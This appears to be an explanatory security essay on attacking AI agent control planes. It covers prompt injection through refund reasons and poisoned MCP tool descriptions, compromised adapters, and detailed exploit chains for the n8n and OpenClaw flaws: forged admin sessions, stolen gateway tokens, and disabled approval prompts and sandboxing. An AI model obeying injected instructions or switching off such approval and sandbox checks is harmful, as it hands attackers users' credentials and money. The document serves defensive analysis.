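# Malformed requests and compromised adapters as attacks on an AI agent control plane

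## What an agent control plane does and who can attack it

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next action and ordinary software carries it out. Companies use agents to answer customers, change records, send email and move money, and each of these jobs requires access to a real service. The simplest way to provide that access is to give the agent the passwords. *KedgeFlow* (He and Yu, 2026) explains that the agent's reasoning then determines which changes reach the service, and that this reasoning may draw on tickets, logs or tool responses that contain text written by a stranger.

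An agent control plane removes an agent's direct access to services. It registers the tools an agent may use, holds the credentials and the policy, decides whether each request may run, and records the decision. This protects the services from the agent, but it also creates a new target because one piece of software now holds the credentials for every service behind it. An attacker who can mislead that software doesn't need to steal them. Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when a caller with less authority induces it to misuse its own. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, applies the idea to agents that act for a chain of people and other agents, but it applies equally to a control plane that holds a payment credential.

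The control plane has a registry that lists the tools and the required format for requests to each one. A gateway receives every tool request and can refuse it. A policy engine behind the gateway checks the requests. In *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents that run computer clusters, the gateway sends the policy engine the agent, the user, the tool, the arguments and some facts about the session. The sample policy lets agents read within their own area, requires human approval for disruptive changes in production, and forbids scaling a service down to zero running copies. A credential store holds the secrets for outside services, and a log records the decisions. All of these parts may run in one process, in which case, as He and Yu note, they share the risk of an attacker taking over that process.

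The adapter is the program behind the gateway that turns an agent's tool request into a call to the target service and returns the result. The target service, such as a bank's payment system, a mail server or a database, carries out the request. Many adapters now use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard through which AI applications discover and call tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) explains the protocol's three components: the host is the AI application that the user sees, the client is the part of the host that sends tool calls, and the server offers the tools. An MCP server is therefore one kind of adapter.

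### A loose term

"Control plane" comes from networking, where a controller sets the rules and separate switches enforce them on the traffic. Writers on agents use the term much more loosely, and Fiddler AI's vendor page *The Control Plane for AI Agents* says it has become a catch-all. Forrester's *Announcing Our Evaluation Of The Agent Control Plane Market* uses it for a system that supervises a company's agents across vendors, and puts the software that builds agents into business workflows in a separate plane. IBM's *What is an agent control plane?* includes support for orchestration among the control plane's functions, along with access control and a registry of agents and tools. OpenClaw is an agent program that people operate from a command line, a web page or a phone, and its *Gateway protocol* calls the protocol between those clients and the gateway the "single control plane". Petri's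 *Workload Security in the Age of Agents* treats any automation with access to real tools as a new control plane, which would include workflow servers, the programs that run chains of automated steps across many services. An authorization service can also fill the role. In *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026), the agent makes a single authorize call to a management server that evaluates the policy.

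For the purposes of attack and defence, software is a control plane to the extent that it registers tools, holds credentials and policy, decides on requests, and records decisions. A workflow server or a personal agent's gateway can qualify, whatever its makers call it.

Papers also use "adapter" for different things. In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) use it for thin wrappers of 200 to 500 lines around the frameworks in which developers write agents, so their adapters sit on the agent's side. He and Yu have adapters on both sides, an "Agent Adapter" that records what the agent proposes and a "Resource Adapter" that calls the target. Below, "adapter" means only the target-side program, because it handles the real service's credentials.

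### One refund, from the agent to the payment service and back

Suppose that an online shop has a support agent. A customer writes that the kettle in order A-1042 arrived broken, and the agent decides to refund 40 euros. In MCP the request looks like this:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "refund_order",
    "arguments": {
      "order_id": "A-1042",
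      "amount": 40,
      "currency": "EUR"
    }
  }
}
```

The gateway first checks the request's format against the registry's input schema for `refund_order`, a machine-readable description of the permitted arguments, such as an order number in a fixed pattern, a positive amount and a three-letter currency code. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) warns that a bare "object" schema accepts an object with any properties, and recommends explicitly banning extra properties for tools that take no arguments. A refund schema without such a ban would let through a request with an extra field naming a different bank account. Whether that field does harm depends on what the adapter does with it.

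The Model Context Protocol (MCP) separates two kinds of failure. A request that breaks the protocol's message format or names a nonexistent tool gets a protocol error. A call with a bad value, such as a date in the wrong format, gets an ordinary tool result with an error flag, so that the model can correct the value and retry. MCP's schema reference also lists invalid tool arguments under the protocol error code -32602, so the boundary is a little blurred.

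Next the gateway establishes who sent the request. The message above doesn't prove this. Since the July 2026 revision, every MCP request must also carry metadata with the protocol version, the client's name and the client's capabilities (omitted from the example), but the client supplies that name itself and could give a false one. The proof is a credential sent alongside the message, usually a bearer token, which works for whoever holds it. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a specification for such gateways, requires the gateway to check that the token is present and readable, that it has not expired or been revoked, and that the application it belongs to is still active. The gateway must repeat these checks for every request. The same MCP revision abolished sessions (Model Context Protocol, 2026), so the gateway can't rely on an earlier handshake to identify the sender.

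Then comes the decision whether this sender may make this refund. Zhu and colleagues write the whole test for a request *r* as a conjunction, here with the names spelled out:

Allow(*r*) = Authenticated ∧ NetworkOK ∧ RateLimitOK ∧ ScopeOK ∧ PolicyOK ∧ BoundaryOK

Every term must be true. For the refund, the scope term covers whether the support agent has permission to issue refunds at all, the policy term could set a limit of 100 euros, and the boundary term covers whether order A-1042 belongs to this shop. The gateway must look up which shop the order belongs to rather than trust the sender. It evaluates the terms in a fixed order and returns the error code for the first that fails, such as `agent.scope_denied`. By default, OpenPort turns a request that passes into a draft for a person to approve, unless an operator has opened a time-limited window for automatic execution.

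Designers disagree about the order of checks. Zhu and colleagues authenticate first, while *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) starts with schema validation, followed by policy, risk and budget checks. The order affects security because an attacker without credentials can reach any code that runs before authentication. Every design has some such code, since a gateway must read at least part of a message to get the token it carries.

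Once the refund is approved, the gateway obtains a credential for the payment service. In He and Yu's design, a credential broker exchanges the caller's credential for one that is valid only at the target, and never forwards the caller's own token. The adapter translates `refund_order` into the payment service's native call. The payment service returns 40 euros to the customer's card and confirms. The adapter wraps the confirmation in a tool result, the gateway checks and logs it, and the agent writes the customer a reply. If the confirmation gets lost on the way back, the agent cannot tell whether the customer has the money, and a second attempt may refund it twice. OpenPort addresses this with an idempotency key, a label on the request that lets the gateway execute it once and answer any repeat with the recorded outcome.

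### Three checks that fail separately

Validation checks that a request has the permitted form and values before the system acts on it. Authentication establishes who sent the request. Authorization determines whether that sender may perform the action. These are separate checks, though people run them together in conversation. Doing one carefully does not cover the others, as the refund example shows.

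The support agent, with a valid token and full permission to make refunds, could send an amount of -40. Only validation would stop the adapter from passing this negative refund to the payment service, which may reject it or charge the customer.

A stranger could send the exact message shown above with a made-up token. The request would be correctly formed, and the support agent would have permission to issue that refund. A gateway that skips authentication, or accepts the client's stated name as proof of identity, would pay the refund.

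Finally, the shop may run a second agent that answers questions about products. It has a valid token and sends a well-formed request to refund 40 euros on order A-1042. The request passes validation and authentication, but it should still be refused because nobody gave this agent permission to issue refunds. He and Yu point out a subtler problem of the same kind, that knowing who sent a request does not establish that anyone approved it, or that its parameters still match what somebody approved earlier.

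Authentication can't distinguish an attacker with a stolen bearer token from the legitimate client. Zhu and colleagues assume that tokens will leak, so they require rate limits, revocation and logging even for requests that look valid.

### Malformed and crafted requests

A malformed request is one that breaks the expected format or that two components read differently. MCP's definition covers only the first kind, requests that fail the protocol's schema. The second kind is more dangerous, because a message that breaks the format usually just produces an error. For example, a refund request might contain the field `amount` twice, once with 40 and once with 4,000. Some JSON parsers keep the first value and others keep the last. If the policy check reads 40 and the adapter reads 4,000, the control plane has approved one refund and executed another, even though both components worked as their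 programmers intended. A common defence is to convert every request to a canonical form, a single standard representation, before any component checks it. He and Yu's gateway rejects duplicate fields.

A crafted request is valid in format, but the attacker has chosen its contents to misuse the receiver. The attacker might put another customer's order number in `order_id` or, if the tool accepts a free-text reason for the refund, fill it with instructions for whatever model reads the text later. Planting text to redirect an agent is called prompt injection. A schema can limit the reason to a string of at most 500 characters, but it cannot control what the string means. Errico and colleagues similarly argue that input validation in general stops some injection attacks but cannot protect a model that interprets well-formed input containing malicious instructions. Stopping a crafted request requires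 authorization based on the particular order and amount, and sometimes human review.

### Who attacks, and from where

The outsider can send requests but starts with no valid credential. This attacker targets the front of the gateway, or any web page or address that belongs to the control plane, and tries to steal a token, find out which tools exist or exploit a weak check. If an adapter listens on a public address, the attacker can also bypass the gateway. Zhu and colleagues assume that an agent cannot reach adapters directly and that the gateway is the only entrance from outside, but operators do not always ensure this. Errico and colleagues cite a count by the security firm Knostic of more than 1,800 MCP servers on the public internet without authentication enabled.

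Such flaws usually become public through advisories, which identify each one by its number in the shared Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Advisories often also rate a flaw's severity from 0 to 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. For example, CVE-2025-32711 is a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers use hidden prompts to extract sensitive data.

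An adapter is compromised when an attacker has influence over its code, updates, hosting or operator. Because it sits behind the gateway as a component the gateway relies on, it can attack from there in three ways.

The earliest point of attack is registration data. According to *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025), the server defines a tool's name, description, input schema and annotations, and the client receives them as given. The model reads the description to choose a tool, so an attacker can put instructions there. *MCPTox* (2025) calls this tool poisoning and distinguishes it from poisoned output because it works before the tool has run. In one attack from *When MCP Servers Attack*, a tool's description says it is a security check that must follow every other tool call, so the model passes it the other tools' results. In the shop, that tool would collect the details of every refund. *Containing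 the Autonomous Operator* has the gateway store a hash, a short fingerprint, of each tool's metadata at approval, which exposes later changes to the description. The hash doesn't protect against what *MCP-DPT* (2026) calls malicious tool registration, where the interface looks benign but the code behind it is hostile. For that, the same design also requires signed software from an internal registry, which helps only if the signer's review catches the hostile code.

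A compromised adapter can also attack through its responses. It can report that a refund failed when the money has been sent, prompting a second refund, or it can put instructions for the model in the result. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* treats every response as untrusted input, with size limits and labels that show where the text came from. Responses can also affect the authorization decision. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the gateway determine which tenant a record belongs to by fetching its details through the adapter. If the adapter returns the wrong owner for order A-1042, the boundary check gives the wrong answer even though the gateway worked correctly.

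A compromised adapter can do the most damage through the credentials it holds. An adapter that can issue one refund with a payment credential can issue others by calling the payment service directly, and the gateway neither checks nor logs those calls. Only the credential's limits or the payment service's own controls can then restrict the refunds.

The designs give less attention to an attacker who has compromised part of the control plane than to a misbehaving agent. Zhu and colleagues list external attackers, compromised agent software, prompt injection, benign failures and operators' mistakes, but not compromised adapters. Rajagopalan and Rao let the adversary take over components and their private keys, but assume that the control plane's registry, policy store, logging and routing are sound. He and Yu put the gateway, the credential broker and the mapping from actions to resources in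 the trusted computing base, the set of components that must be sound for the guarantees to hold. These assumptions are reasonable starting points for a proof, but they mean that a guarantee against a misbehaving agent offers little assurance against an attacker who has compromised the components that the guarantee relies on.

Finally, the agent itself is at the start of the path and has its own valid credential. It may cause harm because someone has taken over the software that runs it, because injected text has redirected it, or because it pursues its task through well-formed calls that happen to leak data or get around a safeguard. Errico and colleagues call the third case the inadvertent adversary. Authentication passes in all three cases because the sender really is the agent, and validation usually passes too.

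Prompt injection is hard to classify as an attack by either an outsider or the agent. Errico and colleagues class people who plant instructions in tickets and emails as separate adversaries, which makes sense for assigning blame. But the gateway still receives the request from the support agent, with the support agent's token. If the broken-kettle message contains hidden text asking for 400 euros, its author never contacts the control plane, so the defences that apply are those against the agent: a ceiling on refunds, a check against the price of the order, and a person who reviews the draft.

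## A mislabelled request that took over n8n workflow servers

n8n is an open-source workflow server. Its users draw each workflow as a series of steps, which n8n calls nodes. One node might receive a message, the next pass it to a language model, and a later one write the answer to a database. Companies run AI agents on it, and the server stores the credentials for the services its workflows use. Attias (2026), in *Ni8mare*, a report for the security firm Cyera, lists Google Drive, Salesforce, payment processors and customer databases among the systems that companies connect to it. An n8n server therefore does much of a control plane's work.

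The report disclosed CVE-2026-21858, a flaw that could let someone without an account become the administrator of an n8n server. The attack went through an ordinary web form, so it would have bypassed a policy check on the agents' tool requests.

### How the label chose the parser

Browsers and web servers exchange HTTP requests, which have headers and usually a body. The Content-Type header labels the body's format, and the sender chooses that label. Browsers label a form submission with an attached file `multipart/form-data`, a format that carries files alongside text fields. Programs that exchange structured data usually use `application/json`.

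n8n receives outside messages through webhooks, web addresses that wait for incoming requests. Attias traced what happens next. A function shared by all webhooks reads the Content-Type header and picks one of two parsers. For `multipart/form-data` it runs the upload parser, which saves each file in a temporary folder under a random name that the sender cannot influence. The upload parser then records the file's location in a field called `files`, inside the object that holds the parsed request. For any other label, the function runs the regular parser, which decodes the body and stores whatever it contains in that same object. If the sender's JSON has a field called `files`, it ends up exactly where later code looks for upload records.

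The form handler, the code behind n8n's web forms, copied each file listed in `files` from its recorded path into permanent storage, where the rest of the workflow could use it. It never checked which parser had run. After a real upload, the path led to a temporary file that n8n had just created, but the sender of a JSON request could set the path to another file on the server. The handler would then copy that file, and the workflow would treat it as the visitor's upload.

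n8n's chat webhook did check for the multipart label before it handled files. The form handler lacked the check, and normal use would not have revealed this because browsers send the expected label anyway.

The request was mislabelled only in the sense that its content type was not the one the form was meant to receive. Its body was JSON, as its header stated, so this flaw differs from those involving requests whose headers and body contradict each other. The CVE record, MITRE's *n8n Vulnerable to Unauthenticated File Access via Improper Webhook Request Handling* (2026), classes the cause as improper input validation. That is fair, but checking the format of the `files` field would not have helped much. A false file path can look just like a true one, so the handler needed to check who had written the path.

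### From one file to an administrator's session

An attacker who makes a server copy a file still has to get the contents back. Attias showed how to do this on a company knowledge base, where staff upload documents through a form and ask a chatbot about them. He sent the form a JSON request that named one of the server's system files, then asked the chatbot what the file contained.

This led to administrator access because of how n8n keeps users logged in. After a login, n8n gives the browser a session cookie, a piece of data that the browser sends back with each request. The cookie contains the user's ID and part of a hash computed from the user's email address and password. n8n signs the cookie with a secret key unique to each installation. The signature is supposed to prove that n8n issued the cookie, but anyone who has the key can produce the same signature.

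On a local deployment, the user database and the signing key were in files on the server's disk. Attias loaded these files into the knowledge base, got the administrator's record and the key from the chatbot, and built a cookie that n8n accepted. He used the hashed password from the database, so he did not have to recover the password itself. Unlike stealing a live token, this kind of session forgery works when no administrator is logged in and nobody clicks on anything.

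As administrator, Attias needed no further flaw to run commands on the server. Attias created a workflow with n8n's Execute Command node, which ran commands on the host, and used it to run one. An advisory from October 2025, GitLab's *GHSA-365g-vjw2-grx8* (2025), had already warned that anyone who took over a user's account could run commands on the host through this node, and described the function as intended.

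An attacker with the administrator's session can do serious damage without executing commands, because the n8n server holds credentials for other services. If the online shop runs its refunds through n8n, for example, the attacker could build a workflow that uses the stored payment credential, and the payment service would receive what looks like an ordinary call from the shop. The attacker could do the same with every other service connected to the server, which is why Attias calls n8n a single point of failure.

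### Which servers were open to the attack

Attias reported the flaw on 9 November 2025. n8n acknowledged the report the next day and released a fixed version, 1.121.0, on 18 November. The flaw was publicly disclosed 50 days later, on 7 January 2026. n8n's *Security Advisory* says the company wanted to give customers time to update and hoped to reduce the risk of widespread attacks. That is a common reason for delay, but the delay left people who ran their own servers with no particular reason to hurry. n8n's release notes also link to the code changes, so an attacker who read them closely could have found the flaw before most operators heard of it. Another researcher, Valentin Lobstein, published a working exploit on the day of disclosure, so operators who had not yet updated had no grace period.

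The CVE record gives the flaw a CVSS score of 10.0, the maximum. The score reflects that the attack works over the network, has low complexity, requires no account or victim interaction, and seriously damages confidentiality and integrity. It does not measure how many servers meet the conditions for the attack, and people disagreed about those conditions from the start.

In *Ni8mare and N8scape flaws among multiple critical vulnerabilities affecting n8n* (2026), the security company Rapid7 says the attack requires a custom web form that accepts file uploads without validating the content type, and that the attacker can read files and "in some cases" go on to execute code. The missing check was in n8n's own code, though Rapid7's wording could suggest that the form's author had left it out. The upload condition was also too narrow, since n8n later corrected its announcement to say that forms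 without an upload field were vulnerable too. This makes sense because the attacker's JSON supplies the file record, so the form doesn't need to ask for a file.

n8n's own list had two conditions: an active workflow that starts with a form submission, and a final form page that returns a file. The second describes one way for the attacker to get the contents back. Attias had used a chatbot instead. An operator who looked only for n8n's two conditions could therefore have missed a server like the one in his demonstration.

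*The Ni8mare Test* (King, 2026), written for the security-testing company Horizon3.ai, made the strongest case against alarm. King agreed that any n8n form could be vulnerable, but argued that few servers combine a public form with a way to retrieve the file. He found no Horizon3.ai customer with an exploitable setup, even among those running vulnerable versions. He also searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, and found more than 70,000 n8n servers but only 76 with n8n's chatbot component.

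Cyera estimated that 100,000 servers were affected but did not explain how it reached that figure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Shadowserver, which scans the internet, counted more than 105,000 vulnerable servers out of over 230,000 in the days after disclosure, and about 59,500 later. Censys, another scanning organisation, found 26,512 servers running versions below 1.121.0. That count includes any servers running versions before 1.65.0, which do not have the flaw.

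A version number shows that a server has the faulty code, but not whether any of its workflows returns files to strangers. Cyera's figure is plausible as a count of servers that needed the upgrade, but an outsider could almost certainly have taken over fewer than that. King's 76 is a poor substitute because it would miss a server that returns files through a form's final page. Nobody has published a measured count of exploitable workflows.

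### Whether attackers have used it

The first official assessments reported no attacks. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded the exploitation status as "none" on 8 January. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in n8n Platform* (2026), dated 13 January, mentions a public exploit but no attacks.

Bangladesh's government response team, BGD e-GOV CIRT, counted 35 internet addresses with servers that appeared vulnerable and saw exploit attempts at some of them. It published these findings on 11 January in *Critical Vulnerability in n8n (CVE-2026-21858) affects Hosts in Bangladesh* (2026). The summary also mentions compromise, but the observations listed under it are of unpatched servers, probing and unusual form submissions.

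In March CISA added a different n8n flaw, CVE-2025-68613, to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to exploit. This flaw lets a logged-in user run code on the server through n8n's expression evaluator (The Hacker News, 2026). Lobstein's exploit had combined the two flaws, using the form to get a session and the expression flaw to run commands.

Baines argued in *n8n Should Have More Than One CISA KEV Entry* that CISA had listed only half of the attack. Reports had linked the exploitation to MuddyWater, an Iranian state-sponsored group that scans for many flaws at scale, and Baines doubted that such a group would have valid logins for all the servers it found. That inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since attackers do collect passwords. His stronger evidence is direct: his company, VulnCheck, had observed attackers using CVE-2026-21858 against decoy n8n servers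 it runs. VulnCheck had added the flaw to its own catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 9 January.

The attempts continued into the summer. *CVE-2026-21858 (GCVE-0-2026-21858)* (2026), an entry in the vulnerability database of CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, includes Shadowserver's record of 53 connections to its decoys on 20 July. CISA's catalogue still did not list the flaw on that date. The entry also includes a February report from KEVIntel, another tracking service, that classes the flaw as successfully exploited with 70% confidence but names no victim.

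So attackers have tried to exploit the flaw, and it would be surprising if none had succeeded against a neglected server. But King's January warning that many outlets label any attempt as active exploitation still applies. Neither the government alerts nor the trackers' records identify an organisation that lost credentials this way.

### Which defences would have broken the chain

n8n's fix was to check the content type. Miggo, a security company that analysed the patch, found that it requires the multipart label in three functions that handle files, including the form handler. This breaks the chain at the first step. A JSON request gets an error, and a request with the right label goes to the upload parser, which chooses the path itself.

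This check works only if every function that reads `files` performs it, and the original flaw arose because one function did not. It also applies only to file uploads. In July 2026 another advisory, GitLab's *GHSA-2x35-3fw4-9jr4* (2026), described a similar mistake in n8n's Send Email node. The node did not check that the message was text, and the underlying mail library could treat a value of another type as the path of a file to read. An outsider could exploit this only if a workflow passed input from an open webhook straight into the message, which is not a default configuration. This flaw did not involve the content type, so the fix in version 1.121.0 could not have prevented it.

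n8n could have stopped the form attack earlier, and for all handlers at once, by rejecting internal fields supplied by the client. The regular parser could refuse any request whose body contains a `files` field. That might break legitimate programs that use the name, so a cleaner design would keep n8n's upload records in a separate object that no request body can write to. Then a handler that didn't check the label would find no files, and the request would fail harmlessly. This would not have stopped the email flaw either, because the dangerous value arrived in a field that outsiders were allowed to fill. That flaw needed a check that the message was text.

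Attias also advises operators to require a login on every form. This keeps strangers out, and in the knowledge-base example it would have caused little inconvenience because only employees needed the form. A login would help less on the shop's form, where people with broken kettles send photographs, because an attacker could register too. Nor does a login fix the flaw, so on an unpatched server any employee with access to the form could still have become administrator. For operators who could not upgrade at once, n8n's advisory in OSV's *GHSA-v4pr-fm98-w9pg* (2026) suggests restricting or disabling public forms and webhooks, which is practical for as long as the business can do without them.

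If the form handler had been unable to read the signing key, an attacker could still have used the file-reading flaw to copy the user database, but could not have signed a forged cookie. n8n already had a setting, on by default, that blocks access to the folder where it keeps its own files. INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute, lists this setting as a protection against a different n8n flaw. Attias read both the database and the key from that folder, so the setting evidently did not cover the form handler's copying function.

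According to n8n's *v2.0 Breaking changes*, version 2.0 by default lets only the operating-system account that owns the settings file read it, and restricts two file-reading nodes to a dedicated folder. The first change protects the key from other accounts on the machine, but it would not have stopped this attack, because the form handler runs as part of n8n, which must be able to read its own settings. The second doesn't apply to the form handler. Properly isolating the key would mean keeping it in a separate process that signs and checks cookies on request without revealing the key, and running the public forms under an account that cannot open that process's files.

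After the form flaw was public, attackers could still take over other people's accounts by reading files. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25052* (2026), from February, describes a flaw that let users who could edit workflows read sensitive files from the host and take over any account on the server. A login requirement would not have stopped these attackers because they had already logged in.

Version 2.0 also disables the Execute Command node by default, which removes the easiest last step of the attack, though an administrator on an older server had other ways to run code. Version 1.121.0 fixed the form handler but not the expression flaw, which n8n fixed in 1.121.1. Even on a server where no command can run, a forged administrator session would give access to workflows and the credentials they use.

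The remaining protection is to store less on each server. Attias imagines a company of more than 10,000 people that shares a single n8n server, where one bad form exposes every department's systems. If the shop ran its public complaint form on a server with no payment credential, and handled refunds on a separate server that the public could not reach, the same attack would expose the complaints but would not let the attacker issue a refund.

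## A crafted link that exposed the OpenClaw gateway's token

The attack on n8n ended with a forged administrator's session. On OpenClaw, the personal agent program mentioned earlier, an attacker didn't need to forge anything because the victim's browser sent them a genuine credential.

OpenClaw is open-source software that runs on a computer its user controls. It was first called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, and by early February 2026 it had more than 149,000 stars on GitHub (The Hacker News, 2026). Its gateway logs clients in, manages conversations with the model, stores settings and API keys, and passes commands to connected devices. *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* (Branquinho, 2026) calls the program a self-hosted control plane. RCE means remote code execution, the ability to run commands on somebody else's machine.

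### How the link redirected the token

Users manage the gateway through a web page called the Control UI. The page communicates with the gateway over a WebSocket, a connection that stays open so either side can send messages at any time. In January 2026, the browser stored the gateway's bearer token, and the page sent it in the first message of each connection.

The page could also take the gateway's address from the link that opened it. OpenClaw's *Control UI (browser)*, part of the project's documentation, suggests this to developers who run the page on one machine and the gateway on another. But depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), a security company's report on the flaw, explains that the page also saved the new address in place of the old one, connected to it immediately, and sent the stored token. An attacker could therefore get the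 token by putting their own server's address in a link. The victim only had to click the link, or visit a page that opened it, in a browser that had already logged in to the Control UI.

Each of these steps is harmless by itself, as depthfirst points out. Plenty of programs save an address, connect to it when they start and then log in. The mistake was that the page never checked whether the new address matched the gateway that the token was for.

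The project's advisory, in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), gives the flaw a CVSS score of 8.8, which is high but not critical, partly because a victim has to open a link or a web page. The advisory lists every version before 2026.1.29 as vulnerable, as does the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026). depthfirst lists versions up to 2026.1.24-1, probably because that was the latest release when its researcher tested the flaw.

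Two teams found the flaw independently, both with automated tools. Branquinho's company, Ethiack, ran its AI penetration tester against an OpenClaw installation on 26 January and had a confirmed attack in about an hour and 40 minutes. The maintainers fixed the code on 28 January and released the fix on 30 January. Branquinho's account, which links to working exploit code, is dated 29 January.

### Well-formed requests with a genuine token

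With the token, the attacker could log in to the gateway as its owner. The requests that followed passed validation because they used the gateway's normal methods, with the right fields and permitted values. They also passed authentication, as requests with any stolen bearer token do. depthfirst found that the token carried the scopes `operator.admin` and `operator.approvals`, which are named permissions that determine which methods a client may call, so the requests would have passed authorization too.

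A stricter format check on the link would not have helped either. The advisory gives the cause as a lack of validation, but the attacker's address was a valid WebSocket address. The page needed to check whether the user trusted the server at that address, which the format can't show.

The token gave access to the owner's messages and to whatever keys OpenClaw could reach, such as those for the payment service Stripe. It also allowed changes to the gateway's settings. In depthfirst's demonstration, the attacker turned off the prompts that ask the user before a dangerous command runs, then moved command execution out of its container, an isolated environment, and onto the machine itself. The attacker could then run any command. This required no flaw in the container, because anyone with sufficient permission could make both changes through the gateway.

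Stealing a control plane's token is worse than stealing an ordinary password because the attacker can use the token to change the rules that limit the agent. Suppose the online shop ran its support agent on such a gateway and required human approval for refunds above 100 euros. An attacker with the token could switch off that rule and then send a refund of 4,000 euros without having to disguise it.

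depthfirst advises users to replace a token that may have leaked, but that may not be enough to remove an attacker. Luz (2026), in *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent*, lists what a client with administrator scopes can do, and the list includes adding scheduled jobs, installing extensions and approving new devices. A scheduled job would keep running after its author's token had stopped working. The owner therefore has to review the settings, jobs and paired devices as well.

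### How a web page reached a gateway on the local machine

By default, the OpenClaw gateway listens only on the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, which programs on other machines cannot reach. Most users kept this default. It didn't prevent the token's theft, because the browser made an outgoing connection to the attacker's server. But it should have made the stolen token useless, since the attacker could not reach the gateway from the internet.

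The victim's browser could reach the local gateway, and it runs code from every page the victim opens. Depthfirst and Branquinho each built a malicious page whose code connected from the browser to the gateway and logged in with the token. The connection came from the same machine the gateway was running on.

Browsers normally restrict this kind of access through the same-origin policy. A page's origin is the protocol, host and port it was loaded from, and the policy stops a page from reading responses from another origin without that server's permission. The policy does not cover WebSockets. When a page opens a WebSocket, the browser sends the page's origin in an Origin header, and the server must decide whether to refuse the connection. The OpenClaw gateway ignored this header. Because code on the page cannot change the header, accepting only the Control UI's origin would have let the gateway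 reject another site's page even if that page had a valid token.

An origin check only stops attacks that come through a browser, because an attacker's own program can put any value in the Origin header. If the gateway is on the public internet, someone with a stolen token can connect to it directly and claim to be the Control UI. The check is much more useful on a loopback gateway, where the browser is usually an outsider's only way in.

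Browser makers have started to restrict public pages' access to the local machine, but Luz found large gaps in these protections in early 2026. Chrome and Edge asked for permission before a public page fetched data from the local machine, but not before it opened a WebSocket. Firefox's restrictions covered WebSockets, but were on by default only for people using strict tracking protection. Safari blocked unencrypted WebSocket connections from encrypted pages. A gateway's developers can't rely on every user's browser to block these connections, so the server still has to check them.

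### What the first fix left open

Version 2026.1.29 made the page ask the user to confirm a new gateway address before connecting. This stopped the silent theft of the token, but the user still has to notice that the address is wrong, and someone who has just clicked a link to their own dashboard may well press "confirm". The gateway also still didn't check origins. According to the patch analysis in SonicWall's *From Token Theft to Full System Takeover*, only later updates added that check.

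A better measure is to tie the stored token to the address it belongs to. OpenClaw's documentation now says that the Control UI keeps a token only for the current browser tab session and the selected gateway address. If a link supplies an address, the user must provide the token explicitly, so confirming a hostile address without thinking should not send the old token there. MCP's rules on tokens are based on the same principle, that a credential should go only to the service it was issued for.

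GitLab's *GHSA-rchv-x836-w7xp* (2026), a March advisory, describes another way the same shared token leaked. When OpenClaw's macOS app opened the Control UI, it put the gateway's token and password in the web address. The page then saved the token in persistent browser storage that scripts could read.

In February, GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) reported that OpenClaw's Gateway tool also accepted a gateway address parameter without sufficient restrictions, which could make the host connect to a server chosen by someone else. The advisory's summary does not mention a stolen token, but a confirmation prompt in the Control UI could not have stopped these connections because they came from the host, not the page.

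Luz found a more serious flaw in the new origin check, which the gateway applied only to clients that identified themselves as the Control UI or the web chat. The developers had exempted the command-line program and the native apps because they do not run in a browser. But each client chose its own label, as the sender did in the n8n attack, so a malicious page could identify itself as the command-line program and skip the check.

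In this attack, the page guessed the gateway's password instead of stealing a token. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts a minute, but it exempted connections from the local machine. Luz's page made more than 300 guesses a second, enough to try 10,000 common passwords in about 30 seconds. Once the page had the right password, the gateway registered it as a new trusted device without asking the user, again because the connection was local.

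Oasis Security's *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026), the announcement by Luz's company, says that any website could take full control of an agent without user interaction. The project's advisory, in GitLab's *CVE-2026-32025* (2026), calls the flaw serious but conditional, because the victim had to open a malicious page and have a password the attacker could guess. The advisory is closer to the truth, because OpenClaw's setup usually generates a long random token that nobody will guess at 300 attempts a second. But Oasis's description was accurate enough for someone who had chosen an ordinary password.

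OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026) scores this second flaw 7.5 under CVSS 3.1 and 5.7 under CVSS 4. The maintainers fixed it in version 2026.2.25, less than 24 hours after Luz's report. Miggo's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4*, a copy of the advisory, lists three changes: origin checks for other browser clients, limits on password guesses from web pages even over local connections, and no silent pairing for browser clients other than the Control UI.

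### Tying access to a device

The usual remedy for stolen bearer tokens is to bind each token to a private key that stays on the user's device. The server sends the client a random number to sign, and a thief who has only the token cannot produce the signature. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol auth* describes this kind of arrangement, in which clients sign a challenge from the gateway and, after pairing, the gateway issues a device token limited to that device's role and approved permissions.

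OpenClaw already used device keys in January, but they did not stop the attack. The stolen credential was the shared gateway token, which was not bound to any device. Branquinho's exploit produced its own signature, and the gateway accepted it. A signature proves that the sender holds a particular private key, but anyone can generate a new key. Requiring a signature keeps out someone with a stolen token only if the owner has approved specific keys and the gateway refuses the rest.

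Automatic approval weakens this protection further. The documentation still says that the gateway automatically approves direct browser connections from the local machine. This is convenient for the owner and fairly safe as long as the origin check blocks other websites. If that check fails, device pairing on a loopback gateway may fail too, as it did in Luz's attack.

Even when a token is bound to a key, a fake gateway could forward the real gateway's challenge to the victim while connected to both, and collect the victim's signature. To prevent this, the signature has to cover the address the client meant to reach.

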